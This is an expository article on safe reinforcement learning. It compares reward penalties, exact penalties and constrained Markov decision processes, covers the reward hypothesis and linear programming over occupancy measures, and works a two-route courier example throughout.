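# Safe action sets and constrained Markov decision processes in deep reinforcement learning

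## Reinforcement learning, rewards and safety costs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts on an environment, for example by moving a robot's joints, opening a heating valve or picking the next word of a reply. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi et al., 2024) lists applications including games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models from human feedback.

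In many settings, an agent can earn a high reward by behaving unacceptably. For instance, a delivery robot can save time by passing too close to pedestrians. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning study this problem. They mostly use the same mathematical model but disagree about whether to account for safety in the reward, set a separate limit, restrict the actions available to the agent, or give special attention to rare disasters.

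### The Markov decision process

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states the system can be in, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the system moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward for that step is r(s, a), and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds because one can always enlarge the state to include the whole past, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*.

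In the *Introduction* to their handbook on Markov decision processes (MDPs), Feinberg and Shwartz give each state x its own set A(x) of available actions. This matters for safety because it lets an ordinary MDP exclude particular actions in particular states.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses. In its general form, π(a | s), it gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected value of the discounted return,

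G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. With γ = 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 today, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 it looks only at the next reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that everything ends at the next step, which gives the agent a rough horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 means a horizon of about two seconds. For safety this choice is not innocent. At that rate a crash ten seconds away carries about 0.6% of the weight of a crash now, and an agent that discounts harm as it discounts reward will hardly see it coming.

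Two further functions do most of the work in the algorithms. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and only then follows the policy. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies a recursion known as Bellman's equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

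The optimal value Q* of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent that knows Q* needs no further planning, because it can take the action with the highest value in each state. An MDP with finitely many states and actions therefore always has a deterministic optimal policy. When the problem also includes a limit on cost, a deterministic optimal policy is no longer guaranteed.

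### What the neural network stands in for

When there are few states, Q can be a table with one entry per state-action pair. Q-learning starts with guesses for these entries. After each step, it moves the entry for the state and action just tried slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current table. The table converges to Q* if every entry is visited enough times and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate.

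A table with a row for every state is impractical when the states are camera images, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The network can take a state as input and output estimated action values or action probabilities. It can represent the value function, the policy, a model of the environment, or several of these at once. Bista (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, starts the deep era with the deep Q-network, which took the screens of Atari video games as input and estimated a value for each move.

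Changing one entry of a table leaves the others alone, while changing a network's weights to correct its output in one state shifts its output in other states too. Murphy warns that Q-learning may diverge under function approximation, and Bista lists as a common pitfall the assumption that convergence results for tables carry over to networks. Safety results call for the same caution, because a theorem about a finite MDP with known probabilities does not by itself apply to a network trained on a small part of a very large state space.

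### Danger during training and after it

An agent that learns by trial and error does not know P or r when it starts, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with probability ε. The random choice does not depend on how much worse the other actions look. In Murphy's example with two actions and ε = 0.1, the worse action has a probability of 0.05 whether the estimated rewards are 5.1 and 4.9 or 9 and 1.

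García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such methods as blind to risk. An agent that explores at random has to enter a bad state before it can mark the state as bad. In their recurring example, a model helicopter, that state can be a crash from which the helicopter cannot recover. They conclude that in high-risk environments no agent can avoid every undesirable situation without outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher.

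The usual way to avoid this is to train in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. But no simulator matches the real machine exactly, and the best results often come from training on the task itself. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) addresses walking robots, which may need repair after every fall during training. Its method hands control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a region that the designer has marked as safe, and it corrects the learning rule to account for the data that comes from that controller. Compared with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, the method cut training falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots, with equal or better final reward.

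These are large factors, but all three robots were simulated, and the recovery controller was ready before training began. On one robot, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions still ended in a fall. The result fits García and Fernández's argument fairly well, since much of the protection came from outside knowledge. Daneshmand and colleagues note that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics, so they aim for as few violations as possible.

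An optimal policy maximises expected return, but it can still return far less than that in some episodes. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger with two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the second 310 + 2γ, so a reward-maximising agent prefers the first. In its worst case, the first policy returns only 44 + 2γ, while the second never returns less than its average. The agent therefore gains one unit of expected return but risks receiving 266 less than the second policy guarantees.

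A treatment policy may improve the average outcome and still leave some patients worse off than they would have been under another treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a harm rate to measure how often this happens and a harm value to measure how much those patients lose.

The reward may also have been wrong from the start. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. More training does not help, since the agent is already optimizing the reward it was given.

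Definitions of safe reinforcement learning differ on when safety constraints must hold. García and Fernández refer to respecting them during learning "and/or" deployment, while Kushwaha and colleagues require both. The difference matters in practice because a method can produce a safe final policy after thousands of crashes in training, and another can prevent those crashes by using a supervisor that isn't meant to remain after training.

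### Cost as a second signal

A natural response is to measure harm separately. Beside the reward r(s, a), the designer defines a cost c(s, a), another number for each step, which is typically 1 when the agent enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. It can also be a graded quantity such as damage or energy use, and one task may have several costs at once. Just as a policy has an expected return, it has an expected total cost:

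J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

If a failure has cost 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, this is simply the probability of failure.

In control engineering, "cost" usually means the quantity to minimise, which is reward with the sign reversed. Here, cost and reward are separate signals, and a policy can be high or low in either.

Researchers disagree about whether a second signal is needed. The "reward hypothesis", which Murphy traces to Richard Sutton, holds that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of one number. Murphy writes that whether this is right depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". If it is right, a separate cost is only a different way of writing down the same goal. Even so, a separate cost has at least one practical merit, because it lets people discuss a limit such as "five failures in a hundred trips" without first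 agreeing how many minutes of saved time a failure is worth.

Given a reward and a cost, there are four main ways of using them:

- The designer subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed price, and the agent maximises the difference.
- The agent maximises reward while its expected total cost stays under a stated limit, which makes the problem a constrained MDP.
- The agent chooses only from a safe action set, the actions after which the system can still be kept out of failure for good.
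- The designer limits the bad tail of the distribution, for example the average outcome in the worst 5% of runs, a quantity known as conditional value at risk.

### A courier with two routes

A small example shows how these differ. A courier makes one trip by one of two routes. The fast route earns an average reward of 10 and fails with probability 0.10. The slow route earns an average reward of 6 and fails with probability 0.01. A failure on either route has a cost of 1, which the rewards do not include. The courier's owner tolerates a failure rate of up to 0.05.

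| Route | Average reward | Probability of failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The courier's problem is an MDP with one decision state, two actions and a terminal state. The action values are Q(start, fast) = 10 and Q(start, slow) = 6, so an agent that considers only reward always takes the fast route. Over a thousand trips it will fail about a hundred times, compared with the fifty the owner had in mind and about ten on the slow route. Each of the four views leads to a different answer for the courier, even though everything is known exactly and the problem involves no network, exploration or sequence of decisions.

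### Where the field came from

The constrained MDP is older than reinforcement learning as a field. In the 1950s and 1960s, operations researchers used Markov decision processes for problems such as managing stock and replacing worn equipment. Feinberg and Shwartz recall that until about the early 1980s most of the theory dealt with Bellman-style optimality equations, which suit a single objective. This direct method usually fails when a second objective is constrained. With a cap on total cost, for example, whether a policy can take a risky action in one state depends on how much cost it incurs in all the others, so one can no longer choose the action for each state separately.

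Linear programming, the standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, offered a solution. Derman (1962), in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains*, showed that it can find the optimal rule for several control problems. The variables in such programs can represent how often the system is in each state and takes each action, and a further constraint can then be added as one more line of the program. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, regards a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book as the starting point for MDPs with additional constraints. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under such constraints, without a restriction that earlier solutions had needed. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the constrained MDP to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. Machine learning did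 adopt Altman's form of it, but the idea was by then about three decades old.

Control engineers instead asked whether a system that starts inside a safe region will ever leave it. Mitio Nagumo published the basic answer in German in 1942, and *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) makes it available in English. The safe region is described by a smooth function h that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Provided that h has a non-zero slope at the boundary, the system stays in the region exactly when its motion does not decrease h at any boundary point. For example, a water tank never overflows if and only if the water level does not rise when the tank is full.

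According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), researchers independently rediscovered this condition several times, around 1970 and again in the 2000s. The important extension was to systems that can be controlled, where the question is whether some choice of controls keeps the system inside. The idea of a safe action set comes from this extension and involves no probabilities or averages. Safety in this tradition means that bad things do not happen, a definition that Ames and colleagues trace to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs.

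By 2015 the reinforcement learning literature on risk was scattered, and García and Fernández organized it into a classification that later surveys still cite. They separated methods that change the objective from methods that change how the agent explores. The first group includes worst-case objectives, objectives that weigh return against risk, constraints, and measures from finance. The second includes demonstrations, advice from a teacher, and exploration guided by a measure of risk. One of their examples is the winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition, which started its search from copies of error-free teacher policies. They admit that the groups overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

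Of these groups, constraints have grown the most since. Kushwaha and colleagues call the constrained MDP the prevalent formalism of recent years, but researchers still don't agree on a single formulation of the problem. Wachi and colleagues review seven common ways of writing the safety constraint.

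## The view that a penalty in the reward is enough

The simplest way to bring safety into an MDP is to charge for harm. The designer sets a price λ on each unit of cost, and the agent maximises a single adjusted reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a)

An MDP with a penalty added to its reward is still an ordinary MDP. Bellman's equation holds, Q-learning and PPO run unchanged, and at least one deterministic policy is optimal. Deterministic policies are useful in practice because, as Szepesvári (2020) points out in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, randomised decisions raise questions of accountability and so are hard to get people to accept in applications such as websites and self-driving cars. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning but acknowledge that penalties are convenient, since they work for any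 differentiable quantity, fit standard training code and add almost no computation to each step.

A penalty also makes the designer state how bad a failure is. Suppose a failed trip costs the courier's owner 30 in refunds and repairs, in the same units as the reward. The fast route then nets 10 − 3 = 7 and the slow route 6 − 0.3 = 5.7, so the fast route is better, even though one trip in ten fails. If a failure costs 60, the fast route nets 4 and the slow route 5.4, so the slow route is better. Neither calculation uses the owner's tolerance of 0.05. A defender of penalties would ask where the 0.05 came from. If it was a rough guess at how bad failures are, the owner would do better to estimate the harm directly.

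### What preferences must be like

Sutton's reward hypothesis, if true, would make this argument fully general. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when that is true. They start from histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and from a person's preferences between gambles over histories. Under their reading of the hypothesis, it holds if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms:

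- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
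- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four are the axioms of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in economics. They guarantee that each whole history has a utility. The fifth lets us split that utility into rewards that depend only on the latest step. It rules out goals such as "take a different route from yesterday's", unless the record of each step includes yesterday's route.

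For safety, completeness is already demanding, because the owner must be able to weigh any number of saved minutes against any chance of an injury. Bowling and colleagues also report that constrained MDPs can violate independence and continuity. In the courier example, with a cap of 5% on the failure rate, the owner ranks the slow route above the fast one, which exceeds the cap. Suppose a fair coin now decides each morning whether the courier stays at home, earning nothing and risking nothing. The slow plan then earns 3 on average and fails on 0.5% of days, while the fast plan earns 5 and fails on 5%. Both meet the cap, so the owner now prefers the fast plan, a reversal that independence forbids. The cap also violates continuity, because a plan exactly at the cap becomes unacceptable as soon as the owner mixes in any further chance of the fast route, without first reaching a break-even point.

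One can read this as an argument against caps. An owner with a 5% cap treats failures as harmless up to that rate and infinitely bad beyond it, and few people value failures that way. The argument is good when the owner alone bears the losses, but weaker when someone else imposes the cap, for example when a city withdraws the owner's licence if more than 5% of trips fail. The reward could include the loss of the licence, but that loss depends on the record over many trips, so the state would have to include that record.

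Bowling and colleagues say their theorem neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. One of them, David Abel, later listed the hypothesis among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024).

### The courier at a price of 44.4

Suppose the owner wants a failure rate of at most 0.05 and tries to get it by choosing λ. The fast route is worth 10 − 0.10λ and the slow route is worth 6 − 0.01λ. They tie when 0.09λ = 4, or at λ ≈ 44.4.

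| Penalty per failure | Value of fast route | Value of slow route | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Fast |
| 30 | 7 | 5.7 | Fast |
| 44.4 | 5.56 | 5.56 | Either |
| 60 | 4 | 5.4 | Slow |

As λ rises through 44.4, the failure rate drops abruptly from 0.10 to 0.01. A courier that took the fast route on four trips out of nine would fail exactly 5% of the time and earn 7.78 on average, but no fixed λ makes that mixture the only best choice. At the threshold, every mixture of the two routes has the same penalized score, 5.56, so a learning algorithm may settle on any of them. Close to the threshold, at λ = 44, the routes' scores differ by only 0.04, and an error of that size in one estimated value can change the failure rate tenfold.

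Szepesvári shows that this problem is general. Whenever only a randomised policy solves the constrained problem, even the best multiplier leaves infinitely many policies tied for optimal, and most of them do not solve it. Szepesvári compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who is certain to play at random. Every strategy does equally well against that opponent, and playing the three moves equally often matters only because an opponent could adapt, which a fixed λ never does.

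In the courier example, no reward can represent the owner's ranking, whether it is r − λc or something more elaborate. If the courier takes the fast route on a share q of trips, its expected value is q · v(fast) + (1 − q) · v(slow). Whatever the two values are, this is a straight line in q, so it can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat. The owner's ranking rises until q reaches 4/9 and then drops, because beyond that point the courier breaks the cap.

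Skalse and Abate (2023) prove much more general results in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They define a task as a ranking of all policies and ask when a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, produces the same ranking. When a task combines several reward signals, such a reward exists only if the task ranks policies by a fixed weighted sum of those signals. A task with a constraint meets this condition only in degenerate cases, where every policy satisfies the constraint, no policy satisfies it, or the constrained signal and the main one rank all policies alike.

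Markovian rewards also mostly fail to express two other kinds of task, risk-averse and modal. Many people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, and economists model this aversion to risk with a utility that flattens out as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward reproduces the standard utilities of this kind across all possible trajectories. Their example of a modal task is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Some reward expresses this instruction in any one environment, but no single reward does so in every environment, because the transition probabilities determine which states the agent can return from. Restricting an agent to a safe action set is much the same kind of instruction, since it concerns what the system could still do.

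These theorems depend on a strict definition of a task. Skalse and Abate note that if the task is only to follow one particular deterministic policy, some Markovian reward always makes that policy optimal. They prefer the stricter definition because training seldom finds the optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too. That seems right for deep networks, but a penalty can still work well enough. A λ of 60 keeps the courier within its cap, though the average reward per trip is 1.78 lower than with the mixture.

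### Solutions that no price selects

Sometimes no λ makes the best route within the cap even tie for the highest score. Suppose the owner insists on the same route every day, and a third route earns 7 with a failure rate of 0.05, which makes it the best single route within the cap. The fast route scores higher than the third when λ is below 44.4, and the slow route does when λ is above 44.4. At 44.4, the third route scores 4.78 and the other two each score 5.56.

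Ramirez and colleagues make the same point with the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, at the limit of the constraint. The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x, which is concave for every penalty weight c, so its minimum lies at one end of the interval. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. For c above 1 it is at 0, which meets the constraint but gives the worst possible value of the objective. Even setting c to the true Lagrange multiplier does not help, because minimising a weighted sum can find only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, and here only the curve's two ends lie on that envelope.

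They also prove a result in favour of penalties. If the objective and constraints are convex and suitable multipliers exist, the constrained solution minimises the penalised objective with those multipliers as coefficients. It is the only minimiser if the original objective is strictly convex.

A finite MDP that allows every randomised policy is closer to this favourable case than to the cosine example. Its attainable pairs of expected reward and expected cost form a convex set, so the only difficulty is that policies can tie on penalised reward. The set need not be convex if the policies are restricted to deterministic ones, as the third route shows, or to those that a given neural network can represent.

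### Finding the right price

Even where a suitable λ exists, the designer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues tested how hard this is on a small classification task. They drew 400 points in two dimensions, half from each class, and trained a linear classifier whose average predicted probability of class 0 had to be at least 70%. Because the classes were balanced, this requirement reduces accuracy. They tried 20 penalty coefficients from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average at or below 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a method that adjusts the coefficient during training, and 15 of them brought the average to 70%.

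The adjusted runs that met the target reached 84% accuracy, while the nearest penalised run reached 74%. The ten-point gap somewhat overstates the difference, because the penalised run had overshot the target, reaching 75%, and a stricter requirement lowers accuracy more. Ramirez and colleagues concede in a footnote that a finer sweep may well find a coefficient between 1 and 2.15 that works. The adjusted coefficient settled within that range, at 1.83. The experiment is therefore evidence that fixed penalties are awkward to tune, and only the cosine example shows that they can fail outright.

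In a second test, they trained an image classifier that could use at most half of its connections. Finding a coefficient that met this limit to within one percentage point took seven full training runs. Training accuracy stayed above 99.9% in all seven, so a bad coefficient here mostly wasted computing time.

Choosing penalty weights takes more work as the number of constraints grows. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a navigation task with one, two and three behavioural constraints, trying seven penalty weights for each constraint. A full grid of these weights would have 7, 49 and 343 combinations respectively, and each agent trained for three million steps. When they added a rule against entering lava, which was often in the way, most of the policies broke the rule or navigated badly.

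In some cases, a suitable penalty is easier to find. In a grid-world experiment in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), penalties of 1, 5 and 10 all looked like good choices, while 0.001 had little more effect than no penalty. However, this method also enlarges the state, so it does not rely on the penalty alone.

Ramirez and colleagues also object to the claim that a penalty keeps the designer honest. A cap sets a level that others can check, and anyone who relaxes it has visibly changed the problem. Lowering the penalty coefficient λ relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. This objection seems persuasive when λ is chosen by trying values until the failure rate looks acceptable, as it often is. A designer who does this has a cap in mind and has not valued the harm. The claim still holds when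 the designer values the harm first, say from repair bills, and sets λ from that. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold.

### Charging only for the excess

Some replies keep the penalty but change its form. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) let the reward change during training. They agree that for some objectives no fixed reward has the same optimal policies, but prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can still solve such problems, including constrained MDPs, if a second algorithm keeps revising the reward. This answers the objection that reward-maximising algorithms cannot handle constraints, but it gives up the fixed penalty. The guarantee also applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, and the final policy may be far from that average.

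Another reply charges only for cost above the limit. With d as the cost limit and κ as the penalty factor, the agent maximises

J_r(π) − κ · max(0, J_c(π) − d)

where J_r is expected return and J_c expected total cost. The kink at d makes this an exact penalty, meaning that a finite κ can give precisely the constrained solution. For the courier, a larger share of fast trips adds reward at no charge until the failure rate reaches 0.05. Beyond that, each extra unit of failure probability gains 44.4 in reward and costs κ. At κ = 100 the slow route scores 6, the fast route 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the mixture 7.78. Any κ above 44.4 selects the mixture, so the tie is gone and the designer no longer has to hit one exact value.

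In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Zhang, Shen and colleagues built a deep learning algorithm, P3O, on this idea. They prove that each policy update has the same solutions as the constrained update if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. (In the courier's case equality still leaves a tie, so κ should be strictly larger.) The designer does not know that multiplier in advance, and making κ very large loosens the bound in their second theorem, which limits the error from using data gathered under the old policy and grows in proportion to κ. They report stable learning over a wide range of κ. But in *CSPO* (2026), Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, who propose a competing method, say that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large factors, and otherwise produce overcautious policies or persistent violations.

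The exact penalty meets the objections about ties and accountability. It meets the second because the limit d is back in the formula, and Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism. But using it means giving up much of the original view. The maximum applies to the expected cost over all trips, so no penalty on individual failures can reproduce it, and Skalse and Abate's theorem still holds. κ also does not express what a failure is worth, since the courier's answer is the same whether κ is 100 or 1,000.

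When training adjusts a policy's parameters, the problem is no longer convex in them, so a penalty method may not reliably find the best policy. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, their method's final policy comes within ε of the best value and violates the constraint by at most ε, both in expectation. Their penalty is β times the square of the constraint violation. The proof uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted. The problem is convex in these frequencies even though it is not convex in the policy's parameters. The theorem answers the non-convexity objection in the cases it covers, and it yields a single usable policy, whereas Zahavy and colleagues obtain an average.

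The conditions are fairly restrictive:

- The MDP is finite, and the policy uses a softmax function, which turns scores into action probabilities.
- The map from parameters to visit frequencies is locally invertible and well-behaved.
- Strong duality holds, so that some finite price on the constraint gives the priced problem the same optimal value as the constrained one.
- β grows in proportion to 1/ε.

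The last condition is needed because the penalty squares the violation, so small violations are barely penalised. The courier would exceed its limit by 22.2/β, giving a failure rate of about 0.072 at β = 1,000 and 0.052 at β = 10,000. The guarantee also needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ sample runs, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many, although Wolf and colleagues expect that a better analysis would reduce this. Their agent also maximises the entropy of its visits rather than an ordinary reward, so it spreads its visits as evenly as possible. The guarantee could plausibly be extended to ordinary reward, which is a simpler function of the same visit frequencies.

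Their experiments also address the tuning problem. In a grid world, raising β from 0.005 to 100 lengthened training from about 2,200 to 10,000 epochs, but once β was large enough to enforce the constraint, the final entropy hardly changed. Over the last 1,000 epochs, 92% of the saved policies kept the violation to 0.01 or less, compared with 51% for a tuned method that adjusts a multiplier. On a pole-balancing task with continuous states, which the theorem does not cover, the figures were 94% and 53%. Setting the coefficient too high with this kind of penalty mostly lengthens training, whereas the courier with a fixed penalty per failure would lose reward on every trip.

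## The view that expected cost should be capped

A penalty on excess cost already requires a limit on cost. A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps that limit as a constraint and drops the penalty. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999, reissued in 2021), the standard book on the model, deals with a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, a low probability of loss and high throughput. The designer picks one objective to optimise and sets limits on the others.

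Formally, a CMDP adds to the MDP (S, A, P, r, γ) a set of M cost functions c₁, …, c_M, a limit dᵢ for each of them, and a distribution μ over starting states. If Jᵢ(π) is the expected total discounted cost of policy π under cᵢ, the problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, M

A policy that meets every limit is feasible. The search covers all policies, including those that randomise and those that depend on the whole history. Each expectation averages over the starting state, the transitions and the policy's random choices, so a single run may exceed a limit as long as the average over all runs does not.

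### Limits instead of prices

The usual argument for this formulation is that people find it easier to set a limit on a cost than to say how much reward would offset it. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a penalty coefficient means nothing on its own, since it only weighs a cost against the reward and any other costs, which may all have different units. A limit is in the same units as the cost it applies to. If the courier's rewards doubled, the penalty coefficient at which the two routes tie would rise from 44.4 to 88.9, but the meaning of a limit of five failures in a hundred trips would not change.

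In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy and colleagues make limits even easier to interpret by using only costs that are 1 when some behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Their navigating agent has to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. If the run never ends, the expected discounted total of such a cost is the discounted share of time spent on the behaviour, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, "in lava at most 1% of the time" therefore becomes d = 1, a limit that designers can calculate without running a trial.

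They concede that limits are harder to choose for other costs. In some earlier experiments with simulated robots, researchers first had to train an agent without a limit to learn what range of costs was typical. The argument that limits can be stated in plain units is strong for failure rates but weak for a cost such as a discounted sum of joint forces, where a designer may have no better sense of the right limit than of the right penalty weight.

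A second advantage is that a designer can state several limits separately. When Roy and colleagues searched for penalty weights instead, they found that with two requirements, two of the 49 weight combinations gave a policy that was both feasible and good at the task. With three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. In a CMDP, the third requirement is one more inequality, which makes the problem easier to write down, though an algorithm still has to solve it.

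Fixed weights also fail to single out solutions other than the courier's mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem. If the agent instead receives a fixed reward per step that depends on where it is, the best policy is generally either to shuttle between the base and the sites, which leaves too little time at the sites, or to stay at one site permanently. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only when the reward is the same everywhere, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

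### A linear program over visit frequencies

Holders of this view can also point out that a finite CMDP is easy to solve when the model is known. Since a cap rules out choosing the action for each state separately, the standard method replaces action probabilities with the discounted visit frequencies that make up the policy's occupancy measure:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Expected return is then a weighted sum of rewards,

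J_r(π) = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

and expected cost has the same form. Both are linear in x, even though neither is linear in the action probabilities.

Not every set of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The time the agent spends in a state has to match the rate at which it gets there, either by starting there or by arriving from somewhere else. If we split off the first step of the sum above and write the later steps in terms of the steps before them, we get one equation for each state s:

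Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · μ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′)

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. These are the flow constraints. Together with x ≥ 0 they describe the possible occupancy measures exactly. The CMDP becomes a linear program:

- maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)
- subject to the flow constraint for every state
- and Σ x(s, a) · cᵢ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · dᵢ for every cost
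- with every x(s, a) ≥ 0

The factor 1 − γ in the cost constraint is easy to omit by mistake. Kushwaha and colleagues leave it out, as does a chapter of lecture notes, *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), although both include it in their definitions of x. Without it, the program would allow a hundred times the intended cost at γ = 0.99.

To read a policy off the solution, one divides the frequency of each action by the total for its state:

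π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′)

The policy can choose any action in states that the agent never visits. This step also shows that memory brings no advantage. A policy that uses the whole past also has an occupancy measure, and the memoryless policy derived from that measure visits each state-action pair as often as the original policy does, so it has the same expected reward and costs.

With 1,000 states and 10 actions in each, the program has 10,000 variables, 1,000 flow constraints and one more constraint per cost. Standard solvers handle this easily, and solution time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In 1994 Altman extended the theory to countably many states and actions in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, where the program has infinitely many variables and has to be approximated by finite programs. When the states are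 camera images, the program is too large to solve, and a neural network has to replace it.

The method also assumes that all rewards and costs share one discount factor. A designer might well want to discount harm less than reward, so that a crash ten seconds away still counts. But each discount factor has its own occupancy measure, and one set of variables no longer describes them all. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg from 2000 for this case: if the constraints all have different discount factors and there are nearly twice as many constraints as states, even checking whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard. (A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.)

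### The courier's solution

The courier makes one decision per trip and there is no discounting, so its occupancy measure is just the probability of each route. The program is small enough to solve by hand:

- maximise 10 · x_fast + 6 · x_slow
- subject to x_fast + x_slow = 1
- and 0.10 · x_fast + 0.01 · x_slow ≤ 0.05
- with x_fast and x_slow at least 0

Substituting 1 − x_fast for x_slow gives a reward of 6 + 4 · x_fast and a cost constraint of 0.01 + 0.09 · x_fast ≤ 0.05. The reward rises with x_fast, so the courier takes the fast route as often as the constraint allows, with probability 0.04/0.09 ≈ 0.444. This is the mixture of four fast trips in nine that no fixed penalty could make uniquely optimal, and its average reward is about 7.78 per trip.

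### Random choices and the starting state

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. In a CMDP, the optimal policy may have to be random and may depend on the starting state, as a two-state example by Szepesvári shows. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second signal. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The expected score on the second signal must be at least 0, and γ = 0, so only the first step counts.

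Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability β. If β is at most 0.5, it can always move right, because the runs that begin on the right earn enough on the second signal to make up for it. If β = 0.75, it can move right only a third of the time. If β = 1, it can never move. An agent in the left state knows where it is, and the consequences of moving are the same in all three cases, yet the best action depends on how likely it was to have started somewhere else. Randomising can also make a large difference. At β = 0.51, the best randomised policy earns 0.98, twice as much as the best deterministic one.

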